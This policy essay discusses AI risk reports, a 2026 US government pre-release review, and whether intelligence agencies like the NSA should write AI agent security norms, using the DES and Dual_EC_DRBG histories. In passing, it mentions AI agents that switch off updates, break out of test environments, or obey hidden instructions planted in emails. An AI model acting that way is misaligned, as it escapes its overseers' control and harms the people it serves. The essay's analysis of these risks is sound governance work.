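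METR's record suggests that a non-profit can be candid. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in its own assessment of that acceleration the same month, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, keeping it from the public on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A security firm in METR's place would have faced the same redactions, so the terms of access and publication probably matter more than the type of organisation.

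Anthropic's policy deals with this better than the October practices do. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements and say whether they think the redactions are justified. But review is mandatory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated research, or when the trust asks for it. Anthropic says it has met that threshold, so its next report, due by about February 2027, may be the first that needs such a review. Google DeepMind commits to less. *The Frontier Safety Framework* promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company unless a law requires their involvement.

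The White House also favours audits. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". A company that selects and pays its auditor, and can refuse to renew the contract, is still policing itself, however expert the auditor is.

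### Company decisions and notice to government

All three laboratories make the final decision on their own releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

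OpenAI's framework also takes rivals into account. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if another lab had already released a similar one. The agencies make no such allowance, and the danger that an office assistant with excessive access poses to its owner does not depend on whether other firms have one.

The ninth of the October practices is to notify government. Anthropic's policy does not promise this for control incidents. It commits the company to publish risk reports and to tell its board about serious breaches of the policy, and it leaves legal duties to other documents. OpenAI covers such duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally. OpenAI says the framework explains how its practices fit laws such as California's and the EU's. The February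 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework said the company aimed to share information with governments about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

Companies have reasons to keep some discretion over reporting. They understand their own systems best, early reports are often wrong, and a report may reveal a flaw that others could exploit. The government argues that only somebody who sees reports from several companies can notice a pattern or warn the next victim. The delay before Australia heard about the Medicare breach is an example of what can happen when notice is left to the company.

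These positions are compatible, since a company can tell the government about an incident and still decide for itself whether to restart the test. The companies also accept that their discretion shouldn't be permanent. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues a frontier training run. It has also asked governments to require security measures and to strengthen public bodies that test models before release. The conflict is harder to resolve when a government uses what it learns to stop a release.

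### The pre-release review of June 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that later events soon created one in practice.

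The NSA takes part in the review. Its staff know what a skilled attacker needs, which helps them judge whether a model could provide it, but that doesn't settle whether an intelligence agency is a suitable reviewer. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. A company's customers therefore don't know which tests a model was given or what result would have counted as too dangerous.

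On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. A company that serves millions of people over the internet may not be able to tell which users are foreigners, so an export restriction can act as a ban on everyone's use.

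OpenAI had a milder experience, initially limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company whose models the government considered a problem.

The argument that this is licensing in practice depends on what companies can safely do. If a company may release a model only when the government doesn't object, and the government has shown that it can have a model withdrawn within days, the company effectively needs permission, even though the process is called voluntary.

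However, no law requires a company to apply for anything, and a developer whose models raise no concern may never hear from the Commerce Department. Two cases in one month are also little evidence of a system, since the government could have been responding to unusual models rather than setting a rule for all models.

Lawfare's description is still more convincing for the few companies at the frontier, because they have to plan for another possible order. For them, the arrangement may be worse than an ordinary licence, because a licensing law would normally tell an applicant which standard to meet, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. The June order offers a period of up to 30 days, but the export controls offer neither a standard nor a way to appeal.

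### When a framework permits a release the government resists

The three frameworks set conditions that each company imposes on itself for releasing a model, and meeting them doesn't override the law. If Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a model and the Commerce Department then issues a binding order against it, Anthropic has to comply, as it did in June. It can negotiate, change the model's safeguards or go to court. A court case would be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on judicial review.

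A request gives the company more options. It could refuse and release the model, but it would risk a binding order and perhaps the loss of its government contracts. It could also agree to wait, or start with a limited release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so that some customers can use the model while the government examines it. A limited release is usually the best choice for the company. It also fits the agencies' advice to expand access in stages, provided the company and the government agree on what would end the restriction. Without that agreement, the government can extend a temporary restriction for as long as it likes.

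The company should also compare its evidence with the government's. Its framework may have permitted the release because its testers missed something, and an intelligence agency may know of an attacker who plans to use the very capability at issue. But the government may be unable to share that information, and the company then has to decide whether to trust a conclusion it can't check. Anthropic puts the public in the same position when it redacts its risk reports.

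Restricting one company's model has limited effect if a rival's model can do the same things. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone, and the same applies to an order against Anthropic alone. The order protects the public only to the extent that the withdrawn models were more dangerous than those still on sale.

A company can also hold back a model that the government has not objected to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei has proposed legislation with risk assessments, testing, audits and limits on the pace of development. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to make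 the terms of its accord binding.

Until such a law exists, the events of June give companies a reason to be careful about what they volunteer. A laboratory that reports a near-miss to the NSA can't be sure the information won't contribute to an order against its next model. The agencies could reduce this worry by stating publicly that they will use voluntary incident reports to warn others and improve their guidance, and when they would pass the reports to the officials who decide on releases.

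## Whether intelligence agencies should set these norms

A laboratory that reports a near-miss to the NSA is reporting it to an agency that both defends computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. Every other agency behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, except CISA, has the same two missions. If the NSA learns of a flaw in a popular AI agent, its defensive staff will want the flaw fixed, but its intelligence staff may want it left unfixed so they can hijack the agent and, for example, read every mailbox in a foreign ministry. This double mission is supporters' reason for listening to these agencies and critics' reason for not doing so.

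### The case for

The argument for letting intelligence agencies write the norms has three premises:

1. They see attacks that others don't.
2. Knowledge of those attacks improves defensive advice.
3. They can share enough of that knowledge for others to benefit.

A signals intelligence agency may be able to read a foreign hacking unit's messages and learn its plans before any victim notices, which no company can lawfully do. But AI companies have the logs of their own models, and the break-ins of summer 2026 came to light mostly through companies, victims and outside researchers. Companies probably know more about how AI agents go wrong, and the agencies know more about what foreign states intend to do with them.

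It is less clear that secret knowledge has improved the advice on agents. Most of the ideas in *Careful adoption* and in the NSA's sheet on the Model Context Protocol were already public. Supporters can reply that secret knowledge helps agencies set priorities even when the measures are well known. If an agency knows that foreign spies usually get in with stolen tokens, it can tell firms to protect tokens first. But *Careful adoption* doesn't rank its recommendations, so if the agencies have this advantage, they haven't used it.

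Sharing is difficult because an agency that explains how it learned of an attack may lose its source. Firms can often act without the explanation. For example, a firm can cancel its old tokens without knowing whose intercepted message prompted the advice. But a bank told to replace its encryption within a year will want reasons, because the work is expensive and can go wrong.

Even if all three premises are true, they support only the conclusion that whoever writes the norms should consult these agencies. A civilian body could take the agencies' advice and still choose the final text.

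### The case against

The critics' argument also has three premises:

1. The same organisation gains from weaknesses in systems it is asked to secure.
2. Outsiders can't inspect its reasons.
3. A security view may neglect harms that involve no attacker.

Agencies accused of gaining from security weaknesses can reply that the same weaknesses harm their own governments. The US government runs much the same commercial software and AI models as everyone else, so a weakness that helps the NSA spy abroad also exposes American departments. This reply fails if the NSA believes that only it can exploit the weakness, a situation its staff call NOBUS, for "nobody but us". A flaw that takes a secret number to exploit may qualify, but a sentence that hijacks an email assistant doesn't, because anyone who thinks of it can type it. The agencies are therefore probably less tempted to preserve weaknesses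 to prompt injection than weaknesses in cryptography.

Outsiders can inspect an agency's advice even when its reasons are hidden. For example, they can see why short-lived credentials help, whoever recommends them. But inspection isn't enough when the advice includes a technical choice that only its designer fully understands, or when the agency has left something out.

A recruiter's agent could pass a security audit because it has minimal access, keeps perfect logs and resists every hidden instruction, yet still reject most applicants over fifty. The agencies do cover some harm without an attacker, such as the agent that switches off updates, and the October practices on control incidents go further. But both cases involve an agent that has weakened security or crossed a limit, and the recruiter's agent has done neither. The agencies can fairly leave discrimination to the bodies that enforce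 discrimination law, as long as buyers don't mistake security guidance for a full test of whether an agent is fit for use.

### The DES cipher

In the 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for civilian use. IBM submitted a design, and the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked the NSA to evaluate it. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), published in 1977. The NSA influenced two parts of it.

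DES, an encryption standard designed at IBM, scrambles data using a set of tables called S-boxes. Neither IBM nor the NSA explained how the designers had chosen the tables, and critics suspected a back door. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of similar messages and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The attack easily broke some other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the attack since 1974, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency helped strengthen the tables.

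The other part was the key. According to the same history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten it from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 256 and 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁸ = 256

A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one day would need 256 days to try every 64-bit key, but less than six minutes to try every 48-bit key. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit DES key in about a day. Few organisations other than intelligence agencies would have paid for one. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

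These two choices are consistent with a single policy. The NSA helped close a weakness that any clever mathematician might find, and favoured one that only a very rich attacker could exploit for the next couple of decades. DES is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument. Secret knowledge made the cipher stronger about fifteen years before the public could have understood why, but the agency's interest in reading messages made it weaker. Outsiders at first also suspected the unexplained tables, which were sound. Everyone could see the short key, and critics objected to it before the standard was final.

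### The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator

Encryption relies on random numbers, and an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating these numbers that the NSA promoted. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden led to its withdrawal (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022).

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes every round. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. In each round, the generator computes two points:

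- *s* × *Q*, from which it takes the output
- *s* × *P*, from which it takes the next secret number

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person sees an output, reconstructs *s* × *Q* and multiplies it by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

This reveals the next secret number and therefore all the generator's later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities.

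The back door is an inference, because no outsider has seen the NSA's *d*, if it exists. Kostyuk and Landau find strong reason to believe that the agency knew the relationship between the points. The leaked documents also list an aim to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

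In March 2006 the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the method's output was biased, a serious fault in any random number generator. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed at a conference how a back door in it could work. NIST nevertheless kept recommending the method until September 2013, when newspapers reported on the Snowden documents. It then advised against using the method and removed it from its recommendations seven months later.

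This history weakens the reply that outsiders can always judge the advice for themselves. Outsiders judged it correctly within about a year, but their criticism had no effect for six more years because the body in charge of the standard didn't act on it.

The case also shows the risk of assuming that nobody else can use a back door. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that somebody had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator with a different point, so someone other than its intended user could exploit the back door.

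In December 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's main defensive division out of the agency. The government left the division there, and in 2016 the NSA merged it with its intelligence division. In 2019 the NSA set up a separate directorate for cyber security, but still under the NSA's director.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, written with the researcher Jason Healey, describes the US government as one of the earliest and most prolific users of such flaws. The NSA's hackers nevertheless considered some of them so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker. To settle such cases, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under its charter of 2017, it works roughly like this:

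1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, notifies the other agencies.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
4. If they can't agree, a board from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the maker normally hears within about a week. If the government keeps the flaw, the board reviews that choice every year.

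The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. The commerce and homeland security departments have votes, so the NSA can't decide alone. But the charter exempts some flaws, such as those covered by agreements with foreign partners or private companies.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The second claim is debatable, because the charter mentions flaws in NSA-approved cryptographic functions. However, it makes the NSA responsible for submitting them, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who distrusts the agency. It is also unclear whether the charter applies to AI agents. It excludes misuse of a product's ordinary features, and an agent that obeys a hidden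 instruction in an email is arguably using its ordinary features.

Published figures don't show how well the process works. The government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept. At a hacker conference in 2016, most of the audience guessed that the NSA's stockpile held hundreds of flaws, but Healey told them it was far smaller, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). Which flaws the agency keeps matters more than how many. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before somebody stole the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 criminals used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months before, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

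AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery could use up the flaws that government hackers depend on. Suppose eight outside teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding a certain flaw this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If AI raises each team's chance to 30%, the combined chance rises to about 94%. A flaw the government keeps would then be unlikely to stay secret for even a year. Daniel and Healey conclude that the process has to change to handle the coming surge in flaws.

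### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A mathematician who works on cryptography called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

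Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

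The government told the public what to do without explaining why. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance lists several encryption methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without stating that anyone has broken them. The guidance also suggests a larger version of RSA, an older method, as a stopgap.

Outsiders tried to infer the rest. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of their attempts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA might be good enough for now. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, told people to assume RSA was affected too. Depending on which of them it believed, a firm would either fix its elliptic curves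 first or try to replace everything at once. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts wanted businesses to move quickly but without panic. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will cost more and take important systems offline.

The secrecy had a good reason, since naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. That reason weakens as more systems migrate, so the government could set a date for publishing the details. Without a date, secrecy that was meant to be temporary could last for years.

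The episode reflects fairly well on the NSA. Soghoian notes that the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as malicious, published the most useful technical information, while NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, posted one short statement with no technical details. If the NSA could exploit the weaknesses, its advice will also reduce how much it can read.

However, this is weak evidence of what the NSA does with a flaw that only it knows about. Two companies had already found these weaknesses, and a foreign laboratory could do the same, so the NSA could hardly have kept them for spying. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had known about them all along, in which case the rush might have been avoidable. There is no public evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. British officials' confirmation that the discovery is real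 doesn't help answer this, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

Firms can follow the NSA's advice to switch to post-quantum cryptography without relying on the agency's word that the new algorithms are secure. NIST chose them through a public competition that took years, in which cryptographers from many countries tried to break the candidates. Firms still have to trust the NSA on how urgent the switch is.

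### Whether the guidance on agents shows an offensive interest

An agency that wanted AI agents to remain easy to hijack could skew its guidance in several ways, some easier to detect than others.

| Possible sign | What it would look like | What the 2026 guidance shows |
|---|---|---|
| An unexplained technical choice | The agency requires its own constant, algorithm or closed program | None; the guidance recommends common methods such as mutual TLS |
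| Weaker advice for the public | Classified networks get stricter rules against the same threat | No known case, but some rules for those networks are secret |
| A telling omission | The guidance ignores a weakness that the agency is exploiting | The published documents can't settle this |
| More information for the agency | Firms send it data that is also useful for spying | The October practices invite incident reports to the NSA |

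The advice itself gives little cause for suspicion. Short-lived credentials, narrow access and fresh checks on every request make an agent harder for anyone to hijack, including the NSA. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, which are outside the intelligence services, recommended much the same limits on access.

If an agent breaks out of a test environment through an unknown flaw in common software, a good incident report will describe the flaw. The NSA's defensive staff could use the report to warn the software's maker, but its intelligence staff could use it to break into a foreign network. The agencies could remove most of this worry by promising to report every such flaw to the maker within a fixed time. The NSA also helps review unreleased models, which raises a similar problem because it gives the agency an early look at very capable hacking tools.

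Stronger evidence of an offensive interest could come from internal documents like those leaked in 2013, or from drafts showing that intelligence staff had removed a useful safeguard. Researchers might also find that a recommended design is weaker than one the agencies rejected. Records of the disclosure process might show that the NSA had kept secret a flaw in a popular AI agent while advising firms on how to use it. No such evidence has appeared, but this is only mildly reassuring, since the public learned of the NSA's aims for encryption standards through a leak.

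### CISA's absence from the White House task force

CISA is the obvious American alternative, because it has no spying mission and already works with power companies and water utilities. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that proposed that CISA lead the protection of AI models and data centres.

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA was absent from the plan, Geller (2026) reported the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, it was still absent from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) cites experts who said that without CISA the group could struggle in its work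 with infrastructure operators.

The task force will soon need those operators' help. In November it discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The law underpinning such information sharing was due to expire in December. An operator is more likely to report an attack to someone it already knows, and CISA has spent years building those contacts.

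CISA may no longer have the capacity to lead. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed reducing its budget by another $700 million. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a thousand people have left, including experts on AI security. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) says companies now find it harder to know whom to share intelligence with. In IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), the security expert Lisa Perdelwitz doubts that CISA can still build programmes that work in practice.

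CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, insists that the agency is ready. The directive, alert and joint guidance that CISA published in 2026 partly support his claim. A November memo, reported in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026), also puts national cyber defence among the agency's top priorities. But publishing an alert takes far fewer people than helping hundreds of utilities act on it. Outside experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) had similar doubts about Gold Eagle, a government programme for coordinating the repair of flaws found with AI. They call its promises overblown, though they think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

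CISA's decline also affects documents it writes with the NSA. If the civilian agency has fewer specialists, the intelligence agency will probably have more influence over the text.

### Other possible authors

| Body | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Contacts with infrastructure operators, and power over civilian agencies | Too few staff |
| NIST | Open procedures, and standards that people use worldwide | Little direct knowledge of current attacks |
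| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and studies how agents misbehave | No regulatory powers, and less experience with ordinary firms' IT |
| Germany's BSI | Large technical staff, legal powers and no spying mission | Answers to a ministry that also oversees police and domestic intelligence |
| France's ANSSI | Separate from France's offensive units | Depends partly on other services for intelligence about attackers |

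NIST has the best record of winning back trust. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, outside experts examined NIST's procedures for a 2014 report by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. The committee wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Kostyuk and Landau found that NIST regained cryptographers' confidence and that no credible alternative had emerged a decade later.

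NIST isn't fully separate from the NSA, because US law requires it to consult the agency on standards. The cr.yp.to blog (2014), by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, proposed that NIST record and immediately publish all its communication with the NSA. Publication would have exposed any pressure over Dual_EC_DRBG much sooner, but it would also prevent the NSA from passing on a secret warning, such as the one about differential cryptanalysis. As a compromise, NIST could publish most of the exchange at once, mark any recommendation that relies on secret evidence, and set a date for reviewing whether the secrecy is still necessary.

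The German and French model separates the missions more clearly but doesn't remove every conflict. In 2015 the German news site Netzpolitik published documents indicating that the BSI had helped the federal police with software for spying on suspects' computers. The BSI had no foreign intelligence mission, but its ministry was also responsible for equipping police. ANSSI avoids this problem by reporting to the prime minister's office, though the prime minister may want both secure networks and good intelligence.

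The UK AI Security Institute is better suited to advise on why an agent leaves its test environment than on certificates. It is part of Britain's science and technology ministry rather than GCHQ, but it works closely with the intelligence services, so relying on its advice would raise some of the same questions about secret evidence.

For AI agents, the most promising arrangement is probably for a civilian body to decide the final text, with intelligence agencies and AI companies as advisers. The October practices came close to this, since NIST's testing centre published them with the NSA and CISA. But a civilian body can reject an intelligence agency's advice only if its own staff know enough to challenge it. NIST's centre has too few people for that, even without the planned moves to the White House.
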